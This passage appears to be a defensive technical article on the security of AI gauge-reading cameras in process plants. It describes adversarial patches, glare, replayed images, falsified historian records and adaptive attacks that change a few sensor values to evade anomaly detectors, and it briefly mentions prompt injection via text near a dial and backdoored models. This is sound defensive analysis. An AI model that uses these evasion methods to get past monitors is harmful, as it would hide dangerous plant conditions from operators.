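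A gauge reader doesn't always stop when it can't read a picture properly. The ETH software sometimes marked the wrong pixels when the needle cast a shadow, which can produce a wrong value. Ho and colleagues would class such a picture as a harmless anomaly. Vision-language models are worse in this respect. Shen and colleagues gave 24 of them industrial pictures in which the needle, scale or display was hidden or missing, and the models often answered with a confident value. Some answers about oil-level gauges were stray text such as "STOP" instead of numbers. A simple format check would reject that text but accept an invented reading such as 6.2 bar.

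The second assumption is that the rest of the plant's software treats a missing value as missing. If the historian fills the gap with the last good reading, switching on a lamp when the pressure is 7.5 bar will keep the log at 7.5 while the pressure rises to 8.6.

Rejecting a suspect image is safe only if nobody needs the reading. Leaving a tank gauge unread for a day may do no harm, but an unread gauge on a line where pressure is building up is dangerous, even if every log entry is accurate. An attacker can therefore hide that pressure by deliberately causing glare, without a model or a targeted attack.

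### Training a model to resist attacks

Instead of detecting attacks, a developer can try to make the model read attacked pictures correctly. The usual method, adversarial training, attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered pictures:

minimise over θ:  E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, up to size ε, that causes the largest error L. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error on average. Liu and colleagues tested a variant of this method on their water-meter reader, and theirs remains the only such test on a meter.

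Training a model to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained a face-recognition model against gradually stronger perturbations. They then attacked it in 20 steps, changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Strongest perturbation in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
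|---|---|---|
| None | 98.94% | 0% |
| 4 levels | 97.45% | 46.60% |
| 8 levels | 96.17% | 69.36% |
| 16 levels | 90.64% | 73.62% |
| 32 levels | 80.85% | 63.82% |

Training at 8 levels seems a reasonable compromise here, while training at 32 levels made the model worse in both respects than training at 16. A plant would need to weigh the lost accuracy against how likely an attack is, because the loss affects every picture and the benefit appears only under attack.

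Ordinary adversarial training doesn't work well against stickers, which change a small area a lot instead of changing the whole picture slightly. When Wu and colleagues simulated the stop-sign stickers, the best model trained this way recognised fewer than half of the signs under strong attack. Taking the most common answer over many noisy copies of the picture raised this to just over 60%.

Wu and colleagues did much better by training the model on pictures partly covered by an adversarial rectangle. Their method slides a grey rectangle over each picture to find where it does the most harm, fills it with an optimised pattern, and trains the model on the result. With rectangles covering about 5% of the picture, the model recognised more than 90% of stop signs under attack and all of them when there was no attack. Its accuracy on road signs in general was about 95%, compared with 98.69% for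 the original model. The attack test used only 40 stop signs, and all the stickers were simulated. Wu and colleagues expect real stickers to be weaker than simulated ones, but that may not hold, because some real interference did more damage than the simulations in the tests on robot cameras.

Training a model to withstand rectangular patches may help less with gauges than with road signs. A model can recognise a stop sign from the 95% that a rectangle leaves uncovered, but the reading on a dial depends on a needle tip that may be only a few pixels wide. If a sticker covers the tip, training cannot recover it, although the rest of the needle may still show the angle. Defences that find and mask a patch cannot recover the tip either.

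Recent work has moved on to models that locate objects, which many gauge readers use for their first step. *PBCAT* (2025) combines small patches with other perturbations in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 pictures. Training on its wider variety of patches improved existing defences by 15.09% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. Adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the defence, could still substantially bypass existing defences, though those with complex or partly random models held up relatively well. In the comparison, a defence's accuracy at finding patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the object, so a buyer should ask how accurate the readings are under attack rather than how many patches the product detects.

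Even a perfect patch defence would not protect against a replayed picture, a false dial face, a blocked needle or an altered record, because the model reads the image correctly in each case.

### When to withhold a reading

When a check fails, the software can withhold the value. Shen and colleagues judge such a policy by its coverage, which is the share of pictures for which the software gives a value, and its selective risk, which is the share of those values that are wrong. If the software gives a value for 80 out of 100 pictures and 76 of those values are right, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. Either measure alone is easy to improve, since software that almost never gives a value can have a very low selective risk.

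The decision to accept a reading shouldn't rest on a vision-language model's assessment of its own answer. The best of the 24 models scored 51.8% out of a possible 100% on a combined measure of how well they judged their own readings. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a rule, applied outside the model, that withholds an answer if the confidence value is missing or below a fixed limit, or if the answer is missing or in the wrong format. If the model states that it can't answer, the system logs the statement but doesn't act on it. Engineers can adjust the limit and measure the effect. The confidence value still comes from the model, however, so a gauge-reading system would need the other checks as well.

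How the software records a withheld value also matters. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of systems that combine five detectors of AI-generated images, forbids using 0.0 to mean that a detector failed. That mistake would be worse on a gauge, because a technician would take 0 bar to mean that the line is safe to open. The study's system gives no answer if all five detectors fail. If only some fail, it gives an answer with a warning, and that answer can be the opposite of the correct one. When a gauge reader's range check has crashed, the reader should withhold the value instead of sending a reading such as 6.2 bar with a warning, because the historian may drop the warning.

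Strict checks reject many good readings. A camera that photographs 20 gauges once a minute produces 28,800 readings a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 288 false alarms a day. Ho and colleagues' method failed to recognise 4 of 45 successful readings. At that rate, a robot reading 60 gauges on its round would have about five good readings rejected. Attacks are rare, so nearly every alarm would be false, and staff would soon stop investigating them. Ho and colleagues say in one place that avoiding false alarms is more critical, but in another that they prefer false alarms to missed failures.

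To avoid false alarms from passing shadows, the software can wait for several suspect pictures in a row before raising an alarm. A patch or smear will still be there. With one picture a minute, waiting for three would delay the alarm by two minutes, which is acceptable for most gauges but not where pressure rises quickly. The software should withhold each suspect value in the meantime. It should also tolerate less uncertainty near an alarm limit. If the alarm is set at 8 bar, a reading of 5 bar with an uncertainty of 0.4 bar needs no action, but someone should check the gauge if the reading is 7.8 bar with the same uncertainty.

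What an attacker gains by blinding the camera depends on how the plant responds to a withheld reading. If a missing value automatically shuts down the process, anyone with a bright lamp can cause a shutdown. If the plant does nothing about missing values, the same lamp can hide a dangerous pressure for as long as it stays on. An attacker could also cause harmless false alarms for weeks until the staff switch off the check. For most gauges, it is sensible to set an individual time limit based on how fast the pressure, level or temperature can become dangerous. If no trustworthy reading arrives within that time, someone has to read the gauge in person or use another sensor.

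## Checking the reading against independent measurements

Checking the image can't reveal that a needle is blocked or that a screen shows a false number. To detect either, a plant has to measure the pressure another way and compare the two values.

### Finding something to compare with

A transmitter is the best choice, since it measures all day and doesn't use the dial. But many plants install cameras because they have no transmitter at the measurement point. iFactory's *AI Vision Analog Gauge & Dial Reading*, a vendor's sales page, presents cameras as the cheaper alternative and puts the cost of replacing 500 gauges with digital ones at $1–2 million, or $2,000–4,000 per gauge, before any lost production. The estimate may be high, because iFactory sells the alternative. Even at that price, a plant could spend $20,000–40,000 to fit transmitters at the ten points where a false reading would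 be most dangerous, and rely on cameras elsewhere.

At the other points, the plant can compare the reading with a second gauge on the same line, although that gauge needs a camera too. A person can also read the dial. Yokogawa, an automation company, describes operators who finish a round and then type in the values of "disconnected" gauges, often only for the record. Those values won't expose a false reading unless someone compares them with the camera's. The operator should also read the dial before seeing the camera's value, because it is easy to confirm a number already on the screen.

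ConductScience's *ConductVision Enterprise* offers the reverse, using camera readings to check what operators write on their round sheets. A mismatch is useful whichever reading is being checked, provided someone goes back to the gauge instead of assuming the camera is right.

The easiest check is to compare a reading with the gauge's own recent readings, and Roboflow advertises alerts for readings that change too fast. Like any comparison of successive pictures, these alerts can fail if an attacker avoids a sudden jump by choosing when to put up a patch.

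### The residual test

Where a transmitter exists, the plant can subtract its value from the camera's. The difference is the residual. It is rarely zero, because both measurements have small errors, so the plant needs a limit:

raise an alarm when |camera − transmitter| > k × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the camera's and the transmitter's errors, which describe how widely those errors normally scatter. The square root gives the normal scatter of the difference, assuming the two errors are independent. The plant chooses k, which sets how unusual a difference must be to raise an alarm.

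Suppose the standard deviations on the 0–10 bar gauge are 0.2 bar for the camera and 0.05 bar for the transmitter. The difference has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.0025), or about 0.206 bar, so at k = 3 the limit is about 0.62 bar. An attacker who lowers the camera's reading by 2 bar will almost certainly trigger the alarm, but one who lowers it by 0.5 bar usually won't. The table shows how the choice of k affects the alarm if the errors follow a normal distribution and the plant compares the two values once a minute.

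| k | Limit | False alarms | Chance of catching a 0.5-bar change in one comparison | Chance of catching a 1-bar change in one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 bar | About 66 a day | 66% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.62 bar | About 4 a day | 28% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.82 bar | About one in 11 days | 6% | 80% |

The 0.2 bar is 2% of the span, in line with the relative error of less than 2% that *Under pressure* reports, but that relative error isn't a standard deviation. If 0.2 bar were the average size of the error, the standard deviation would be about 0.25 bar and the limit at k = 3 would rise to 0.77 bar. Real gauge readers also occasionally make huge errors, such as misreading the scale, which would cause more alarms than the table predicts.

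Changing the reading from 8.6 bar to 6.2 bar produces a residual of 2.4 bar, nearly four times the allowed residual. But an attacker who only wants to bring the reading below the alarm limit of 8 bar needs a change of just over 0.6 bar, which a single comparison would catch about half the time. The transmitter would still show 8.6 bar, so the simplest remedy is to let either measurement trigger the high-pressure alarm.

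Averaging makes the test more sensitive. The average of ten residuals has a standard deviation of about 0.065 bar, so the limit drops to 0.2 bar, and a steady 0.5-bar falsification is well above it. Averaging reduces only random errors. If the camera always reads 0.15 bar low because of its mounting angle, the plant has to measure and subtract that error.

If the software updates that correction automatically every week, an attacker who can control the error precisely could exploit it by lowering the reading by 0.1 bar a week. The residual would never come near the limit, yet after 24 weeks the reading would be 2.4 bar too low. The plant should therefore change the correction only after somebody has checked the gauge against a calibrated instrument, and it should keep a record of the total correction.

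A time gap between the two measurements can also cause false alarms. If the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute and the software compares a picture with a transmitter value from two minutes later, the residual is 1 bar even though both measurements are correct. The software should use the transmitter's value from the moment the camera took the picture.

### Pressures, flows and levels that have to agree

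A plant without a transmitter at the gauge may have one nearby. On a water line with no flow, a transmitter 10 metres below the gauge should read about 1 bar more because of the weight of the water between them. Flow changes this difference, so the estimate is less certain than a direct measurement. If the estimate adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, the limit at k = 3 rises from 0.62 to about 1.1 bar. The test would still detect a change from 8.6 to 6.2 bar but would usually miss a change of 0.6 bar.

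Mass balance is a more general check. Whatever flows into a tank and doesn't flow out must still be there. For a tank with straight sides:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

Suppose a camera reads the level glass of a tank with a floor area of 5 square metres. If 10 cubic metres an hour flow in and 4 flow out, the level should rise by 1.2 metres an hour. A reading that stays at 2 metres must be wrong, unless there is a leak or a flow meter is wrong. The calculated level becomes less accurate over time because small errors accumulate. If the measured difference between inflow and outflow is off by 0.2 cubic metres an hour, the calculated level will be off by nearly a metre after a day.

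Utilities can use similar comparisons to check bills. *Detection of False-Reading Attacks in the AMI Net-Metering System* (Badr, Ibrahem and colleagues, 2020) studies customers who have solar panels and a single meter that records consumption minus generation. The team trained a model to compare the meter data with sunlight and temperature, which a customer can't alter. The model caught more false readings, with fewer false alarms, than one that used only the meter readings. Gauge readings should likewise be compared with something the likely attacker can't alter.

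### Checks that learn what is normal

Writing down every physical relation in a plant takes a lot of work, so researchers also train models on plant records to learn how the measurements normally change together. They often test these models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical process, with 41 measured variables and 12 that the controller can adjust. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) uses this simulation to compare an attack that closed a valve with a natural disturbance. The two had almost the same effect, and both shut the process down after 17 hours and 43 minutes, so even an alarm that detects every problem may not show whether somebody caused it.

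Simple statistical methods can do well against attackers who don't adapt to them. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The experiment added nine kinds of false data to the facility's normal records and allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal samples, or about three a day at one sample every 30 seconds. At the second of four severity levels, the best traditional statistical method for each kind of false data flagged nearly all the altered samples for seven of the nine kinds. The best neural network never flagged more than 12%, although neural networks did much better on the simulation.

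One of the 11 methods used only the measurements' rate of change. It did no better than chance when the false data added a constant to the measurements, and it scored a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one. Methods that compared the values themselves detected the stuck sensor easily. A plant that buys rate-of-change alerts should therefore combine them with another kind of check.

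None of the families of methods in Blakely's main comparison flagged replayed data. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, however, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found that replay in water systems raised more alarms unless the attacker replaced at least 95% of the measurements. The results probably differ because Blakely replayed old normal data over new normal data, so the other sensors had no abnormality to record. In the water systems, replay had to hide a real disturbance, which the untouched sensors still recorded. This is closer to the case of a gauge whose picture shows 6.2 bar while the actual pressure rises.

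Attackers who adapt to the check are much harder to catch. Erba and colleagues changed 4 of 82 sensor values, and the share of attack data that one detector flagged fell from 68% to 12%. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a similar result from a water-treatment testbed, where changing an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors was enough to hide real attacks. These attackers could rewrite data on the network, which someone who can only put a sticker on a gauge couldn't do.

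Models that diagnose faults have similar weaknesses. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, tested three neural networks that identify the type of fault in the Tennessee Eastman process. Without an attack, the networks were right 89% to 91% of the time. Changing the readings by 0.015 standard deviations cut one network's accuracy from 89% to 60%. If the pressure on the example gauge normally varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, that change would be less than 0.01 bar, too small for the residual test to detect.

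An attacker who saw only the networks' inputs and outputs did about as much damage as one who knew their parameters. The defence that worked against the widest range of attacks lowered one network's accuracy on normal data from 90% to 77%. Combining two milder defences kept accuracy at 89%, but strong versions of one attack still succeeded.

The attacks in that study could change every sensor value. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) changed only one variable and misled Tennessee Eastman fault classifiers almost as often as the strongest comparable attack that changed every variable. A false gauge reading could be that variable, but an attacker would need to control its value precisely.

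People who want to steal electricity have a reason to evade these checks. In *SearchFromFree*, Li, Yang and Sun (2020) trained three theft detectors on real smart-meter data and simulated thefts, and the detectors were 87% to 97.5% accurate. The most accurate one caught almost none of the false records made to evade detection when the attacker had the model, and about 20% when the attacker had only a substitute model. Smart meters send 48 readings a day, whereas a customer who photographs a meter may send one a month, which gives an attacker fewer numbers to adjust but also gives the utility less to check.

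Detectors can also learn from data that is already false. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that stored records can contain traces of attacks or distorted values, which a detector treats as normal. If a gauge reader has used the wrong scale since it was installed, a model trained on its history will learn the wrong pressures.

For a gauge that has a transmitter, the residual test is the better first choice, because an engineer can calculate which errors it will miss. A learned model is more useful as an extra check across many instruments.

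### Voting among three measurements

When two measurements disagree, the residual doesn't show which one is wrong, but a third measurement can. In two-out-of-three voting, the plant raises an alarm or shuts down when at least two of three measurements cross the limit, so a single faulty sensor can't cause or prevent the response. For example, if the limit is 8 bar and the camera reads 6.2 while two transmitters read 8.5 and 8.6, the alarm still sounds.

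Voting gives the wrong result if most of the readings share an error. Suppose two cameras read an altered dial as 6.2 and 6.3 bar, while a transmitter correctly measures 8.6 bar. The two false readings would outvote the correct one. The plant should count the dial as one vote, however many cameras face it.

Voting can also hide evidence of an attack. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* describes a test on Tennessee Eastman data in which fault masking kept operation stable but significantly reduced the detection of attacks. A three-way vote, which the test didn't use, has a similar effect when it discards the reading that disagrees without recording it. The system should log every disagreement, even when the vote gives the right answer.

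### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers use extra sensors because independent failures rarely coincide. If each of two checks fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times (1% × 1%).

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, gives the example of a calibration mistake on a whole bank of redundant transmitters. Suppose a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that affects both. The shared failures then occur 0.1% of the time, and the remaining 0.9% for each check can still coincide by chance:

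0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

Both checks now fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as before. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause, so adding similar sensors hardly helps. With two-out-of-three voting and the same figures, the chance of a missed alarm would be about 0.12%, compared with 0.03% if all three sensors were independent. A different type of sensor, calibrated by someone else, would probably help more than another of the same type.

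The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows how several checks on the same liquid level can all fail. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official US investigation report, records 15 deaths and 180 injuries. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the level indicator on a tower was wrongly calibrated, the redundant high-level alarm didn't sound, and dirt covered the sight glass. Poor maintenance was common to all three faults, and a calculation based on separate failure rates would not account for that.

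CSB's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* calls for several level indicators on distillation towers and for control-room displays that show the material balance. With such a display, operators could have seen that more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it, whatever the level indicator showed. Nobody had attacked the instruments at Texas City, but these recommendations would also make an attack harder.

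### Why failure rates don't describe an attacker

A joint failure rate of 0.01% describes how often two faults coincide by chance, but an attacker can cause both at once. If both checks depend on the same dial, altering that dial defeats them every time.

An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can also wait until a transmitter is out of service and only the camera is left. A transmitter with 1% downtime is out for about 3.7 days a year. Plant operators should therefore count the separate things an attacker would have to alter, and check whether one person could reach them all. The table lists what each second measurement shares with the original camera reading.

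| Second measurement | What it shares with the camera reading | What would make both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another model reading the same picture | The camera, picture and dial | An old picture |
| Another camera facing the same dial | The dial and needle | A blocked needle |
| A person reading the same dial | The dial and needle | A turned dial face |
| Another gauge on the same branch pipe | The connection to the line | A closed valve on the branch |
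| A transmitter with its own connection | Possibly the network and historian | False entries for both values |
| A mass balance | Possibly the network and historian | False flow values that match the level |

A second gauge with its own camera exposes a bent needle on the first gauge, which a second camera pointed at the same dial can't do. But if both cameras use the same network, an attack on that network could falsify both readings.

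ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on the industry group's blog, sensibly recommends treating the camera as one sensor among many and sending mismatches to a person. It also claims that fooling two or three data sources at once is "exponentially harder" than fooling one, but this is true only if each source requires separate access. An attacker who can edit the historian may find it as easy to change three values as one.

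### Protection that doesn't use the reading

A plant shouldn't depend on a camera reading to prevent an explosion. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant from day to day, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when something goes wrong. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says one reason to keep the two separate is to reduce common-cause and systematic failures, though it notes that integrated designs are increasingly common.

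On the example line, a pressure switch with its own sensor might stop the pump at 9 bar, and a spring-loaded relief valve might open at 9.5. Neither uses the camera, so a false reading of 6.2 bar can't prevent them from working. But neither acts at 8.6 bar, so the false reading could still hide an abnormal pressure for days and leave these devices as the only protection.

Engineers often use a layer-of-protection analysis to judge whether the protection is sufficient. They estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise and multiply that rate by the probability that each safeguard fails. If the pressure would become dangerous once in 10 years, the control system fails to prevent this one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100, the expected accident rate is once in 10,000 years. Primatech warns in *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* that common-cause failures affect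 this kind of analysis. If two safeguards both took the pressure from the camera, one false reading could disable both, and multiplying their failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the accident rate.

IEC 61511 limits how much a plant can rely on its control system in such calculations. The *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that clause 9.3 caps the credit at a factor of 10 and allows no more than two control-system items in one accident scenario, subject to independence requirements. The presenter adds that a standby control computer doesn't count as redundancy. Similarly, a second camera on the same dial adds little redundancy. A gauge reader that sends its values through the control system would presumably fall under the same cap, and a plant would first have to justify giving it any credit.

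A protective function can also unintentionally become dependent on the camera. An engineer might let operators bypass the pressure switch during maintenance whenever the camera shows less than 2 bar. A false low reading could then defeat protection that was previously independent of the camera.

### Requirements, advice and practice

IEC 61511-1 covers the separation of safeguards in clause 9.4, which IEC's published contents list for edition 2.1 describes as "requirements for preventing common cause, common mode and dependent failures". A plant that follows the standard has to assess whether one cause could disable several protection layers. If any layer uses the camera's readings, that assessment should include the camera.

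A guest author for ISAGCA advises comparing a camera's reading with other sensors and sending mismatches to a person. Plants can buy rate-of-change alerts from Roboflow and checks on round sheets from ConductScience, but the product descriptions aren't evidence that these checks catch deliberate falsification.

There is much less evidence of what operators do. Yokogawa's description of people typing in gauge values after a round is a vendor's account, though it matches the rounds that EPRI describes in nuclear plants. A search found no plant operator's account of comparing a camera with a transmitter, and so no published record of how large the residuals are in service or how many alarms they cause. To use the test, a plant would have to collect its own residuals for a few weeks, with somebody checking the gauge by hand, before choosing a limit.

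## Testing, security practice and legal duties

Before a plant relies on a gauge reader, it should find out how often the software would miss a dangerous pressure. A vendor's average accuracy doesn't measure this, so the plant has to decide what error it can tolerate and run its own tests.

### How large an error the plant can accept

On the example line, a separate pressure switch stops the pump at 9 bar. The camera alarm sounds at 8 bar so that operators can act before then. The reading can be too low by at most:

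tolerable low error = (9 − 8) − fastest rise × (time between pictures + time to respond)

Suppose the pressure can rise by 0.05 bar a minute, the camera takes a picture every 2 minutes, and operators need 10 minutes to respond. The pressure can rise by 0.6 bar in those 12 minutes, which leaves a tolerable error of 0.4 bar from the 1 bar margin above the alarm limit. If the pressure could rise twice as fast, it could exceed that margin by 0.2 bar, and even a perfect reader would warn too late. More frequent pictures wouldn't solve this, because the pressure would rise by the full 1 bar while operators were responding. The plant would need a lower alarm limit or a faster response.

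The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other government agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It advises owners of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI.

Readings that are too high need a separate limit. If the pressure normally stays below 7 bar, the software can read almost 1 bar too high without causing a false alarm. A single tolerance of "plus or minus 0.7 bar" would be too strict for these errors and too loose for readings that are too low.

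### Why a low average error can mislead

Suppose a plant tests two AI gauge readers on the same 1,000 pictures. The pressure is between 4 and 7 bar in 980 of them and between 8.5 and 9.5 bar in the other 20. Reader A is very accurate at normal pressures but reads every high pressure 2 bar too low, perhaps because its training pictures rarely showed the needle there. Reader B always reads 0.2 bar too low.

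| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 980 normal pictures | 0.05 bar | 0.2 bar |
| Average error on the 20 high pictures | 2 bar | 0.2 bar |
| Average error on all pictures | 0.089 bar | 0.2 bar |
| High pressures read as below 8 bar | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Reader A's average error is less than half of Reader B's, yet it misses every alarm. A test report should therefore state how many high pressures the software read as normal, how far its worst low reading fell below the true pressure, and how many pictures it returned no value for.

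Few plants would raise the pressure on a working line to 9 bar just to take test pictures. An engineer can instead connect a gauge of the same model to a hand pump, put a calibrated instrument beside it, and photograph the dial across its whole scale with the plant's own camera and lamps.

### Separate tests for accidents and attacks

Glare, dirt, blur and a camera knocked out of place occur at some natural rate. If a plant includes them in a test about as often as they occur on site, the failure rate in the test estimates how often the software will fail in normal use.

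An average failure rate doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker chooses whatever works. Suppose testers try 50 printed patterns and only one causes errors, making the software read 8.6 bar as 6.2 bar in every picture. The average failure rate is 2%, but an attacker would use only that pattern and succeed every time. For deliberate alterations, a test report should give the largest harmful error the testers caused, what they knew about the model, and how long they tried.

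ISAGCA recommends including printed adversarial patterns in the factory acceptance test, in which the buyer checks equipment before taking delivery. Testers should vary the lighting and camera angle. ISAGCA cites field tests in which site conditions reduced the success of patches by up to 64%.

ISAGCA suggests testing with known adversarial patterns. This is easy but not very demanding, because a pattern made for one model is often less effective against another. The vendor has the model's parameters and could design patterns specifically against it, so a buyer could ask for such tests in the contract.

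The test should also include the simpler methods. Testers can fit a false face to a spare gauge, block its needle, replay an old picture or change the range in the settings file. If the software is a vision-language model, they can also put a misleading note beside the dial. The software will almost certainly report a wrong value in some of these cases, so the test should measure whether any other check detects the error and how long that takes.

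CISA recommends testing first on equipment set aside for that purpose, next on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. For a gauge reader, that could mean testing with stored pictures, then with the gauge on a bench, and finally with the installed camera. During the last stage, the software's readings could go to a separate log while staff continue their rounds.

Any defence the vendor adds needs the same tests. ISAGCA advises randomly compressing, cropping or slightly blurring pictures before the model reads them, to disrupt attacks that depend on exact pixel values. On a small dial, blur could also hide the needle tip, so the plant should count missed alarms with and without the blur.

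### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the software makes a harmful error in a share p of readings. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

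| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad readings a day at that rate, with one picture a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 42 |
| 300 | 1% | 14 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.4 |

Even after 300 tests without a failure, one camera could still produce as many as 14 bad readings a day. A single failure in the 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

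Reader B caught all 20 high pressures in its test, which supports only the claim that it misses fewer than about 14% of them. The 980 normal pictures don't strengthen that claim, because only a picture of a high pressure can test whether the reader misses one.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera can take 300 pictures of one gauge in a few seconds, but they amount to little more than one trial. If failures depend mainly on the gauge's design, 30 pictures of each of ten designs are closer to ten trials than to 300, and the bound is about 26%.

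The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Software that passed 300 trials in summer may fail in low winter sun. The bound is also of little use for predicting attacks. If 300 stickers fail to fool the software, the next could still have more than a 1% chance of success, because an attacker can learn from the failures and design a better one.

### Security measures for each access route

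Testing shows how the software responds to an alteration. Security measures make alterations harder to carry out or easier to notice, but no single measure protects against every route of attack.

| What the attacker can reach | Suitable measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge and its surroundings | Numbered seals, cleaning, comparison with a reference photograph | Someone shines a lamp on the dial between inspections |
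| The camera or robot | Locked mounting, lens checks, security updates, a separate network | A technician with permission misuses it |
| The picture on its way to the software | A digital signature with a time and a serial number | A genuine camera photographs a false scene |
| The model and its settings | Approved versions, a second person to approve changes | The approved model already contains a backdoor |
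| The logged value | Restricted editing rights, stored pictures | The picture itself is false |
| The equipment that responds to the value | Independent protection, confirmation by a person | The person believes the false value |

A seal on the case can reveal that someone has opened the gauge to turn the dial face or block the needle. The seal needs a number that the inspector checks against a record, or an attacker could fit a new seal. It won't reveal a sticker on the glass. To check for one, the inspector can compare the scene with a photograph from the day of installation, wipe the glass, and compare the needle with the logged value.

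ISAGCA advises putting cameras and their computers on their own network segment, without direct internet access, and updating them on the same schedule as other control equipment. CISA recommends that the plant's network send data out to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need permanent access to the plant. An attacker who takes over a cloud-based gauge reader then has no existing connection to the pumps and valves.

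To sign a picture, the camera combines it with the time, the camera's identity and a serial number for the picture, then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. It signs the hash with a secret key. The receiving computer checks the signature and rejects any picture that is too old or has a serial number it has already seen. Without the time and serial number, an attacker could resend last week's picture of a gauge reading 6.2 bar, because its signature would still be valid.

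ISAGCA recommends hashing pictures and keeping the originals on storage that nobody can overwrite. An unsigned hash gives weaker protection than a signed one, because someone who can replace both the picture and its hash can make them match.

Version control should cover the range file, the stored crop and the alarm limits as well as the model. The plant should repeat the acceptance test after any change. This is harder when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can withdraw it. Google, for example, shut down the instrument-reading model that had scored 93%. CISA suggests asking vendors where they host their models, whether the product can run on site, and whether the operator can turn off its AI features. It also wants vendors to tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice.

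Stored pictures let an investigator tell a misread gauge from a faulty one. Saving one picture a minute takes about 32 gigabytes a year at 60 kilobytes each, the average size of the Copel meter photographs. Higher-quality pictures would take more space but preserve more evidence. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes the AI system from people and other machines.

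The formula for test failures also gives the number of stored pictures staff need to check. If an attack has affected 1% of pictures, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An attack that lasts one hour a month affects only 60 of the month's 43,200 pictures, so staff would need to sample about 2,150 for the same chance. A plant could instead have a second program reread every stored picture, and staff could check only those where the two readings disagree.

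A reading shouldn't directly open a valve, restart a pump or allow someone to switch off a safeguard. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For a gauge reader, a threshold might be three withheld readings in a row, after which someone goes to read the gauge in person. Staff have to practise reading gauges for this to work, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode such skills.

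### Voluntary guidance and standards

CISA and its partners advise plants to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to have specialists attack their AI systems regularly. They describe all the actions in their guidance as voluntary. Its two worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance, so a plant would have to adapt the advice to cameras and dials.

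The agencies' strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they are unreliable and can invent answers. A vision-language model uses a language model to produce its readings, so the warning should apply to it too, at least where those readings are used to decide whether the plant is safe.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for attacks and sorts them partly by what the attacker wants to damage. An altered picture that produces a false reading is "evasion", which violates the system's integrity. Slowing a model down violates its availability. Text on a sign would come under indirect prompt injection, which can violate either integrity or availability. Buyers can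 use these terms to specify which attacks a vendor should test. The taxonomy, which is also voluntary, leaves out ordinary inaccuracy and doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, so a plant can't use it to decide whether 0.4 bar is a reasonable tolerance.

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, is more useful for designing the network. The standards call for grouping equipment with similar security needs into zones and controlling the connections between them, called conduits. Cameras could form one zone and the safety system another, with no conduit that lets the cameras send commands. This separation does little against physical attacks, such as a sticker on the glass. The standards are binding only where a law, regulator or contract requires them.

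CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. A vendor's certificate for one of those AI standards is therefore little evidence of how often its system would miss a pressure alarm.

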